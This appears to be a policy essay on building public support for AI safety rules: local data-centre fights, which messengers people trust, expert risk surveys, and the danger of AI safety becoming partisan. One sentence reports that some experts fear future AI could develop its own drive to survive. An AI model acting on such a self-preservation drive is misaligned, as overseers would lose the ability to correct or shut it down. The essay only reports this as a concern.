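People who fight a zoning application for a data centre soon find out how much water its cooling system uses and who pays for a new power line. Local groups educate others by spreading this information. But residents seem to have wanted the information because they already had a problem to solve. Organisers of a workshop on AI risk usually have to explain the problem first and hope that people will then want to act.

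Residents also had something definite to do. They could oppose a specific site at a scheduled council meeting, where a vote can stop construction. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. These numbers aren't fully comparable, since signing a petition is easier than joining a march. But the petitioners also had a much better chance of getting what they asked for, and people are more likely to make an effort when they expect it to work.

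The revolt is therefore weak evidence that teaching people about AI creates a movement. It is better evidence that people will learn about a technical subject when it affects their bills or land and a decision is coming soon. Organisers of AI workshops could schedule them before a hearing on specific legislation and explain who will decide and when.

### From data centres to AI safety

Residents who help to block a data centre may not go on to support AI safety policy. In the Annenberg panel survey, opposition to nearby data centres rose sharply between spring and summer 2026, while demand for more regulation of AI barely changed. If opposing a data centre quickly made people want stricter rules for AI, that demand should have risen more. But four months may be too short for the effect to appear, and the question about regulation did not mention safety tests.

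Developers could also satisfy many residents without making AI safer. Suppose a company agrees to pay for its own power supply, recycle its cooling water and build ten miles further from the nearest houses. The neighbours may reasonably drop their opposition, and the company can still train the same model. Some residents object to AI itself and would continue to oppose the project, but nobody knows how many.

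The groups could still be a good place to teach. Their members already attend meetings, know their local officials and distrust promises from technology companies. The AI Safety Awareness Project offers libraries a discussion kit called "AI & Data Centers: What Are They Building?", which moves from the buildings to what they are for. That topic follows more naturally from a planning dispute than a lecture on superintelligence would.

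Researchers could easily test whether such a discussion builds support for AI safety policy. They could find 60 local groups willing to hold one, randomly assign half to hold it immediately and half to wait three months, and then survey the members of all 60. The survey should ask whether members would contact a legislator about a specific AI testing bill even if the data centre planned for their area were cancelled. Members who would do so only while the project was going ahead would be allies in opposing the data centre, but safety advocates could not count on them afterwards.

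## What AI specialists can contribute, and whom people trust

AI specialists may do more good by supporting local teachers than by replacing them. A volunteer with a discussion kit can lead a meeting about a data centre, but may be unable to tell a resident how an auditor would test the AI models that run there. A specialist could explain that, but might not know why the town distrusts the developer. Polls suggest that Americans trust independent experts on AI more than they trust companies or the government, and that they also trust people they know.

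### Six roles for specialists

AI specialists' most visible role is speaking to audiences. They can prepare for objections and answer them on the spot. Before Nate Soares spoke at Harvard, his host collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety, as Kestin and Soares describe. But if a bus driver asks whether new scheduling software breaks the union contract, a union steward will give a better answer than Soares could.

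Checking course materials takes less time, and each correction improves every later class. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had experts from both sides check its briefings on AI bills. A specialist could do the same for a library's slides, for example by adding the missing median to the slide on extinction risk. Someone who knows the audience still has to check whether the examples make sense to people who have never used a chatbot.

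Specialists can also train people who already have an audience. If one specialist trains 20 stewards and each steward talks to 20 colleagues, the lesson reaches 400 people. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which teaches online creators about AI safety, told Transformer that the dangers are not hard to explain to people without technical backgrounds, including Singh's parents. Creators have a relationship with their followers that a specialist can't supply, but they may get details wrong, so they need someone to ask when a follower raises a difficult question.

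Union negotiators may need technical advice on whether a contract clause would work, but only the members can decide what they would give up to win it. A clause that promises human review of automated decisions means little if the reviewer sees only a score and has 30 seconds to approve it. The inventory of technology clauses at the University of California, Berkeley, is an example of expert help, although the centre that compiled it specialises in labour, not AI safety.

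Lawmakers need to know what a safety test can and cannot detect. In July 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Specialists also brief politicians privately. In February 2026, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's office in Berkeley, according to Transformer. They could explain the danger to Sanders but not speak for thousands of Vermont voters, as a union leader there might.

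Employees of AI companies can describe problems that outsiders cannot see, and they may risk their jobs by doing so, which makes their warnings more believable. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*, by the law professor Kate Andrias, describes a letter from more than 600 Google employees asking the company to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain decided to unionise, partly over military uses of AI. In 2018, a staff campaign led Google to say it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage. These employees know their own systems well but are not necessarily experts on how AI affects a hospital or a warehouse.

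### Whom people trust on AI

In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency had 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation each had 21%. Of those surveyed, 17% trusted none of the options.

Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, which makes the result more credible. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* found much higher trust in technology companies, but independent experts were still trusted most.

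| Survey | What people trusted them to do | Independent experts | Companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Govern AI | 56% | 50% (technology companies) | 35% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Make decisions about AI | 43% | 15% (AI companies) | 20% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate AI (choose three) | 48% | 21% (AI companies) | 33% (a new agency) |

The gap between 15% and 50% is far too large to be sampling error in surveys of this kind. It may exist partly because "tech companies" include firms whose products people have used happily for years. Experts' lead is more reliable than any single percentage, but trust in them is not overwhelming, since more than half of Navigator's respondents did not pick independent experts even with three choices.

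Distrust of AI developers extends beyond the United States, though opinion is less lopsided than one might infer from Anthropic's figure. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

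Americans are also divided over whether to trust their government to regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 25 countries, reported in Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but only 44% of Americans had at least some trust, and 47% had little or none. An official from a federal agency might therefore face a more sceptical audience than a university researcher would.

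These polls mostly asked who should govern AI, and people may want someone else to teach them about it. The public relations firm Edelman reports in *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Boom* that people were about twice as likely to trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI as they were to trust a chief executive or government leader. The firm was advising employers on how to win staff over to AI, but a union could use the same approach to warn them about it.

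Other evidence for relying on friends and colleagues is less direct. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that more Americans trusted than distrusted their family (by 7 points) and friends (by 5 points) to use AI responsibly. For AI companies, distrust exceeded trust by 14 points. But someone can trust a sister to use a chatbot sensibly without thinking she understands how it might help to make a weapon. A colleague who teaches from materials checked by an independent expert would combine personal trust with trust in expertise.

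"Independent" may also mean different things to different people. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

### Does a trusted speaker change more minds?

Testing whether the speaker matters requires giving people the same message from different speakers, but experiments on AI messages have mostly varied the message. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Each author made a different argument, so the results can't separate the effect of a famous name from that of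 the argument.

Brodeur and colleagues attributed one of their texts on AI and energy use to a news outlet. That text appeared to have a larger effect on support for environmental rules than the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers could test directly and cheaply whether a speaker's job affects how much they persuade an audience. They could film one actor giving a five-minute talk on AI safety tests, then introduce the actor to different groups as a bus driver, a university researcher or an engineer at an AI company. With about 1,200 participants divided randomly among the three groups, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two. They should ask participants afterwards whether they support a specific bill, since people may like a speaker without agreeing.

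### Specialists with a financial interest

An instructor whose employer sells AI has a reason to play down its dangers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Those who worked for companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their pay may have influenced them, or optimists may be more willing to take such jobs.

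Many adults doubt AI companies' motives too. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said that companies draft AI regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% said these drafts mainly protect the public. Teachers might reasonably have similar doubts about lessons that AI companies pay for, such as those at the AFT's academy.

Excluding everyone with a link to a company would also have drawbacks. An engineer who has tested unreleased models may know about failures that no professor has seen, and many unions could not pay for large training programmes themselves. Disclosing the funding helps listeners judge what they hear, but it does not stop a funder from removing a slide that reflects badly on it. The union should therefore choose the instructors and have the final say over the materials.

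Researchers already make similar arrangements. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers disclosed that the bank had reviewed the design and stated that it had not influenced data collection, analysis or reporting. A union could publish a similar statement with its course.

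Safety advocates have interests as well. An author may want to sell books, and a nonprofit that raises money to prevent extinction would struggle if donors stopped worrying about that risk. The field's ties to industry are also a problem. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared them to a world in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. An audience should know a speaker's past employers and donors, and who paid for the event.

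### Teaching a subject on which experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about the existential risk from AI. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. An instructor who presents either view as the expert consensus misleads the class.

The best-known estimates of extinction risk from AI, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, come from 1,321 AI researchers who responded to a 2023 survey question. A few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

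These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and researchers disputed them from the start. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that most respondents probably weren't performing "a careful risk analysis". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods were.

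The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent estimates, from a survey in May and June 2026. The institute asked experts to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

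| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of human power, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, slow progress | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, rapid progress | Median 10% |

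An instructor could frighten or reassure a class by choosing which of these surveys to cite. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% by late 2030. The institute's median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030, under the institute's own definition, at 1%, even with rapid progress. Much of the difference probably comes from how the surveys define catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Instructors should give the definition whenever they cite one of these percentages.

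Experts may also rate a danger as real without making it their main concern. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each more common answers. Including every answer about control, advanced AI, general safety or human disempowerment would raise the total to at most 12%. But because researchers gave only their top worry, their answers don't measure how many dismiss extinction.

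Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. In the institute's survey, the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 35% for the median member of the public. A lesson about events of this size would therefore be closer to mainstream expert opinion than one that treated extinction as nearly certain.

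Instructors can also explain why experts disagree. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, one cluster saw future AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, while the other saw it as an agent that might develop its own drive to survive. Those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. They might not have heard the best arguments, or they might have found the subject implausible and stopped reading.

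Safety researchers were a small part of Field's sample, but they were much less likely than other experts to think people overstate catastrophic risks. A safety researcher invited to speak may make the case for concern very well but represent the doubters poorly, so inviting a second expert who disagrees would help.

Showing that experts disagree could reduce support for a drastic law, such as a long pause, but support for milder rules depends much less on fear of catastrophe. In Field's survey, 43% of experts thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% therefore held both views.

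### Talking down to the audience

Specialists often think the public misunderstands their subject, and sometimes they are right. UCL's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, concluded that AI researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public. The researchers wanted people involved when a technology is in use rather than when researchers decide what to build. More of them named public misunderstanding (5.4%) than existential risk (3.4%) as their greatest worry about AI.

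That survey covered AI researchers in general, but critics inside the AI safety movement describe a similar attitude within it. Some object to advocates who answer worries about data centres with a "well, actually". Even an accurate correction can leave residents feeling that an outsider is calling them stupid. John Sherman told Transformer that the movement's local spokespeople should not be "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". Singh, who grew up in India, doubted that a movement could protect people whose voices it left out.

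The commentator Anton Leicht worries about the opposite mistake, simplifying existential risk for people who may lack the background to contribute productively, though he told Transformer that he had no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else. His concern is reasonable for technical questions, such as how to design a test for dangerous capabilities. It applies less to how much risk a town should accept in return for jobs, because a computer science degree doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide that.

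A specialist can respect people and still disagree with them. Suppose a resident says that a new data centre will drain the town's wells, and the specialist knows that its cooling system recycles water. The specialist should say so, but might add that the company has not promised to publish its water use and that the council could demand that it does. The resident then has a correct fact and something to ask for. If the specialist doesn't know how the cooling works, it is better to admit that than to guess.

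### Planning a session

Suppose a bus drivers' union invites a university researcher to a 90-minute session on AI, chaired by a steward. In the first minute, the researcher explains who pays their salary, who funded the session and which risk worries them most. Listeners can then decide how much to allow for the researcher's possible bias.

The drivers then talk for about 20 minutes before anyone shows a slide. They might mention cameras that score their driving, or ask whether driverless buses will replace them. The steward answers questions about the contract, and the researcher explains what the scoring software can and can't detect. The researcher also learns which examples are relevant to the drivers.

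About half an hour goes to the wider risks. The researcher describes a documented failure, then shows the 2% and 10% estimates together and explains what they measure. A colleague who thinks AI will remain a controllable tool presents the opposing view. If none can come, the steward can read out objections the union collected beforehand.

The rest of the session is about one bill, such as one requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents. The researcher explains who would have to report, how quickly and to whom, and gives the industry's best argument against the bill. The steward says when the legislature will vote and how to contact the local member. The researcher should also say plainly that the bill would not stop the bus company from buying driverless buses. Drivers who want protection from that need a clause in their next contract, and the steward can tell them when contract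 talks begin.

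## Whether outreach divides the public by party

Outreach could reduce support for AI safety policy among one party's voters without much changing the average. For example, if bus drivers hear about an incident-reporting bill at their union hall, the bill could lose support among the Republicans if they conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory AI standards to no regulation. If a campaign then raised support by five points among Democrats and lowered it by five among Republicans, overall support would hardly change, but the partisan gap would triple from 5 to 15 percentage points.

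### How a new issue becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how American state legislators handled AI before either party had a settled position on it. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed their survey. They also traced the debates behind AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to.

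In 2019, Idaho passed a law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that such software was free of bias. Supporters warned a House committee about racial bias, and one representative replied that the systems did not consider race or nationality. A spokesman for defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", arguing that the existing bail system was already unfair.

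The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then changed the argument, complaining that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor" and offering to rewrite the bill around transparency. Legislators removed the requirement to prove fairness. The final version let the public inspect the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

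The bill also had unusual supporters. The director of the American Bail Coalition helped draft it. The coalition represents bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over software that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some earlier opponents became interested once the discussion was about the government's use of technology and not just crime.

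Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing, by contrast, passed on a party-line vote. The debate centred on discrimination against protected groups. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, some Republicans voted for a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, a tougher kind of rule. Six academics had spoken or written in favour of that bill, and only two witnesses had opposed it.

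These cases suggest that the same technology can unite or divide a legislature, depending on how people present it. They can't show which trigger matters most, because several changed at once. In Idaho, for example, legislators switched to a less divisive problem and a milder tool in the same amendment. The researchers also looked only at bills that became law, and all the debates took place before ChatGPT.

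### Applying the triggers to a union campaign

A union that says the problem is billionaires taking all the profits invites an old argument between the parties about wealth. Talking about jobs may be less divisive. In the survey of legislators, 30% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of automating labour outweighed the benefits, a much smaller gap than on police use of AI (51% and 18%). A steward could also point out, as Chaney did, that nobody outside an AI company can check how it tests its models.

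The choice of policy tool looks riskier for unions. Of the Democratic legislators, 67% wanted formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38% of the Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Support for more government expertise in AI was also about 31 points lower among Republicans. The parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products, but with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap of 20 points could easily have gone undetected.

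Union involvement may itself trigger a partisan split. Jacobson and colleagues did not ask about unions, but when they asked legislators whom to listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. A hearing with unions on one side and the Chamber of Commerce on the other would look a lot like Colorado's insurance debate. The example of the bail insurers suggests that one remedy is to find businesses that also want the rule. For instance, a hospital that could be liable when an AI system fails has its own reasons to want outside tests. But such allies will defend their profits and may leave when the bill no longer serves them.

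The last trigger is the easiest for a union to overlook. If its leaders present model testing alongside the PRO Act, they tie AI safety to a dispute over union rights in which most politicians took sides long ago. A separate bill about unsafe products would avoid that. But labour policy does not always divide the parties. In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The bill left the House labour committee without debate and passed with support from both parties. Some Republicans objected two years later, when an amendment required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity.

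### How divided Americans are

Legislators' opinions from 2021 are a poor guide to what voters think in 2026. Among voters, the size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question asked.

The gap between parties is smallest when pollsters describe a safety rule. An AI Policy Institute poll found that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. The parties differed by five points on mandatory standards, which could be due to chance, since only about 340 Republicans took part. The poll used volunteers from online panels and offered "no regulation" as the alternative, which few people of any party would choose.

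The gap is much wider when people judge what the government has done. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done too little to regulate AI. A likely reason is that the question also measures opinion of President Trump's administration. A Republican who wants safety tests may trust Trump to introduce them. In a 2025 Pew survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well.

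Republicans' and Democrats' views of OpenAI have also diverged. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had publicly clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, had a gap of only one point. A speaker who attacks "the AI companies" may therefore sound more partisan than one who explains what a particular test would check.

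Competition with China is another sensitive subject. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% |
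| Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% |
| Limit AI exports to adversaries | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 72% |
| Oppose new data centres nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 50% | 32% |
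| US leadership in AI is very or extremely important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |

People who want America to lead do not necessarily oppose safety rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) found that a majority would accept stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. An instructor can expect Republicans to ask about China and should prepare an answer, but the question need not end the discussion.

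Democrats now seem more worried about AI in general than Republicans. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, according to a Pew analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%. A year later, the AI Policy Institute found 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they fit a familiar pattern in which people worry more when the other party holds the White House.

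AI is still less partisan than most issues. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight.

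### Beliefs about jobs

Unions have the most to teach about job losses, and the parties differ on that subject. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues questioned 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 about AI's effects on wages, prices and hiring. Their abstract for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that a significant share of people saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers. These people preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Beliefs about AI already divided voters along party lines.

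*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) sorts survey respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers: complementers, who think AI will help workers; substituters, who think it will replace them; sceptics, who doubt its effects; and uncertains. Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. This should worry organisers on the left, because a class that convinces members that AI will replace them might help a campaign against immigration as much as one for safety tests. However, the survey shows only that these opinions go together.

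Part of the partisan gap in job worries may come from people's work rather than their ideology. *The Politics of AI* (2026), which uses Gallup surveys of American workers, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. This gap in use was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education. Democrats also tended to hold jobs more exposed to AI. If that explains some of their greater worry, Democrats and Republicans who do the same job should differ less in how much they worry than they do in national polls. A union meeting about the software at one depot or hospital might then be less partisan than a public rally.

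### Does teaching itself polarise people?

The best-known reason to fear that education divides people comes from research on climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 Americans. Respondents took a test of basic scientific knowledge (for example, whether antibiotics kill viruses) and of their ability to solve problems with numbers. They also rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

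People with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused indifference. The researchers also compared people by their values. Those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. Knowing more went with slightly more worry among people who favoured equality (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among people who favoured hierarchy (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the best informed.

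Kahan and colleagues suggest that this behavior is sensible for individuals. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City can't change the climate but could lose friends by expressing worry about it. People who are better at reasoning may be better at finding arguments for what their friends already think.

The survey did not test teaching, so its results may not apply to a class on AI. Knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms is also very different from knowing what a climate law would do. The correlations were tiny, with scientific knowledge and skill with numbers accounting for less than 2% of the variation in worry within either group. Values explained far more of the difference between the groups, which would have existed without any teaching.

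Later research has weakened the explanation further. Kahan and other colleagues had run a related experiment in which people interpreted a table of results about gun control. Being good with numbers helped people read the table correctly only when the right answer suited their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five divisive subjects. This time, people who were good with numbers did better whether or not they liked the answer. People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their side, but this bias was no larger among those who were good with numbers.

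The pattern may also be partly specific to climate change. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that educated people were more divided in their factual beliefs about global warming and, to some extent, income inequality, but not about immigration. They were more accurate on both climate and immigration.

In *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing view of climate change after seeing evidence, and 8.8% did so on nanotechnology. AI is more like nanotechnology, because it is newer than climate change as an issue and has a shorter partisan history. Nearly all of those whose views on nanotechnology hardened had already believed strongly in its benefits, so AI enthusiasts may be the people whose views are most likely to harden after a class. In *Enhancing endorsement of scientific inquiry increases support for pro-environment policies*, a fact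 sheet about the scientific method raised adults' support for environmental policies, whether they favoured hierarchy or equality.

Teaching therefore probably doesn't divide people by itself. It is more likely to do so when people already know which answer their side expects, because they can use what they learn to defend that answer. This is a reason to teach about AI soon, while half the country agrees with neither party.

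*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a trial that may help explain how group loyalties affect opinions about AI. The plan was to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask some to reflect on their economic group, some on their cultural group and some on neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The registry entry, last updated on 6 September, contains no results. Any future results could show whether asking people to think of themselves as workers changes what they want done about AI. The policy questions cover inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination, but not safety tests.

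### Signals from politicians

People learn which answer their side expects partly from elite cues, which are signals from politicians, parties or other leaders about what position to take. Cues from the opposing party can also push people away from the position that party supports. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 opinion polls to track scepticism about climate change from 1986 to 2014. They argue that Republicans became more sceptical largely because they kept hearing Democratic leaders call for action.

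The order of events supports Merkley and Stecula. Big Think reports that scepticism among Republicans rose after Democratic messages became more common, while changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages. Their experiment, in which nearly 3,000 adults read about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, supported the same conclusion. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) likewise traces conservatives' doubts about global warming largely to what political leaders said, but finds no such link for evolution, so leaders evidently have more influence on some scientific subjects than on others.

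On this evidence, Bernie Sanders is a risky spokesman for AI safety. He is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Republicans who hear about superintelligence mainly from him may reject the idea because of who is presenting it. An openly progressive organisation such as the Guardrails Alliance runs a similar risk, because Republicans may react to the word "progressive" before they hear what the organisation is asking for.

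The left-wing campaign against data centres has so far shown no sign of causing a backlash among Republicans. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to pause construction in March 2026. Between the Annenberg surveys of February–March and June–July, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. However, many Republicans may never have heard of the bill, and someone can oppose a nearby data centre without supporting a national pause. Concern about electricity costs may also have outweighed any dislike of the bill's sponsors.

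Outreach that avoided Sanders would not keep AI free of party cues either. Republicans already have a signal in favour of speed from their party's leader, since Trump has declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world".

### Would a union campaign lose Republicans?

The risk of dividing the public by party seems greatest when a campaign combines several partisan cues. Suppose a union president appears with Bernie Sanders, attacks billionaires and calls for a new federal agency, a tax on automation and a pause on frontier AI. A Republican watching on television would have several reasons to see the event as Democratic politics, even if the speakers also called for safety tests. The unions' April 2026 event with Sanders against "AI oligarchs" had some of these features.

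But unions also reach Republicans whom other groups on the left do not. Many union members vote Republican, and they may hear about AI from a steward who also votes Republican. Some conservatives also criticize AI, including Steve Bannon, who backed the same declaration as the unions in March and spoke at the same assembly as Sanders in September. Bannon's involvement makes the cause harder to dismiss as a project of the left, although one well-known ally is weak evidence that ordinary Republicans will support it.

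Some advocates may also prefer a partisan issue to one that neither party champions. If both parties mildly approve of safety tests, neither has much reason to spend time on them. A party that saw AI safety as its own issue might put it in its platform and make its members vote for it. Colorado's insurance bill became law without Republican votes because Democrats controlled the legislature. Idaho's bill passed unanimously, but only after its supporters dropped the requirement to prove that the software was fair.

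That argument works better in states Democrats control than in Washington. In those states, Democrats can pass a safety law alone, as long as they hold power long enough to protect it from repeal. In Washington, even if they control both houses of Congress, Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A federal law before then therefore needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Advocates who let AI safety become a Democratic issue would in practice have to rely on state laws or wait for a new president, which is a long wait given how quickly AI is developing.

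### Ways to limit polarisation

Choosing a different speaker has the most direct evidence of any remedy. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or national security. They attributed the appeal to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. It could have a greater effect when attributed to military or Republican leaders. Kahan and colleagues also recommend using speakers from different cultural backgrounds.

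A union could apply this by asking a local pastor or a member who is a veteran to introduce a session, though the evidence only partly supports doing so. Serving military officials speak with authority on national security, and a retired sergeant may not have the same effect when the subject is model testing. The experiment did not include any clergy.

Bolsen and colleagues gave each message a single source, so their study is even less direct evidence about paired speakers, such as a Democrat and a Republican who endorse the same bill. The Republican might reassure Republicans, or the Democrat might still put them off. Researchers could find out by showing 2,400 Republicans the same short message about an AI testing bill, attributed to a union president, a Republican veteran, both or no named source. With 600 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of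 about 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups.

Academics may also help. The state legislators of both parties ranked them second of seven groups to listen to on the ethical and social effects of AI. But Democratic legislators gave academics more weight than Republicans did on AI in general, and the parties' supporters differ in how much they trust scientists, so people won't necessarily see a professor as neutral.

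A union can ask for a narrow policy more easily than it can find new speakers, and it has full control over what it asks for. Mandatory tests before release had equal support in both parties, while 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured "government-led" standards. Presenting tests as a matter of national security to win over Republicans could backfire. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models, fewer in both parties than supported ordinary safety tests. The two questions differed in other ways too, but these results are no evidence that Republicans need the national-security framing to support testing.

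A request narrow enough to win support from both parties may produce a law with little effect. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", which Republicans accept to avoid stricter rules and Democrats accept as a first step towards them. The parties may then disagree as soon as someone proposes the next step. A union that asks only for incident reports should therefore decide beforehand what the bill must keep, such as a deadline and a penalty for companies that hide an incident.

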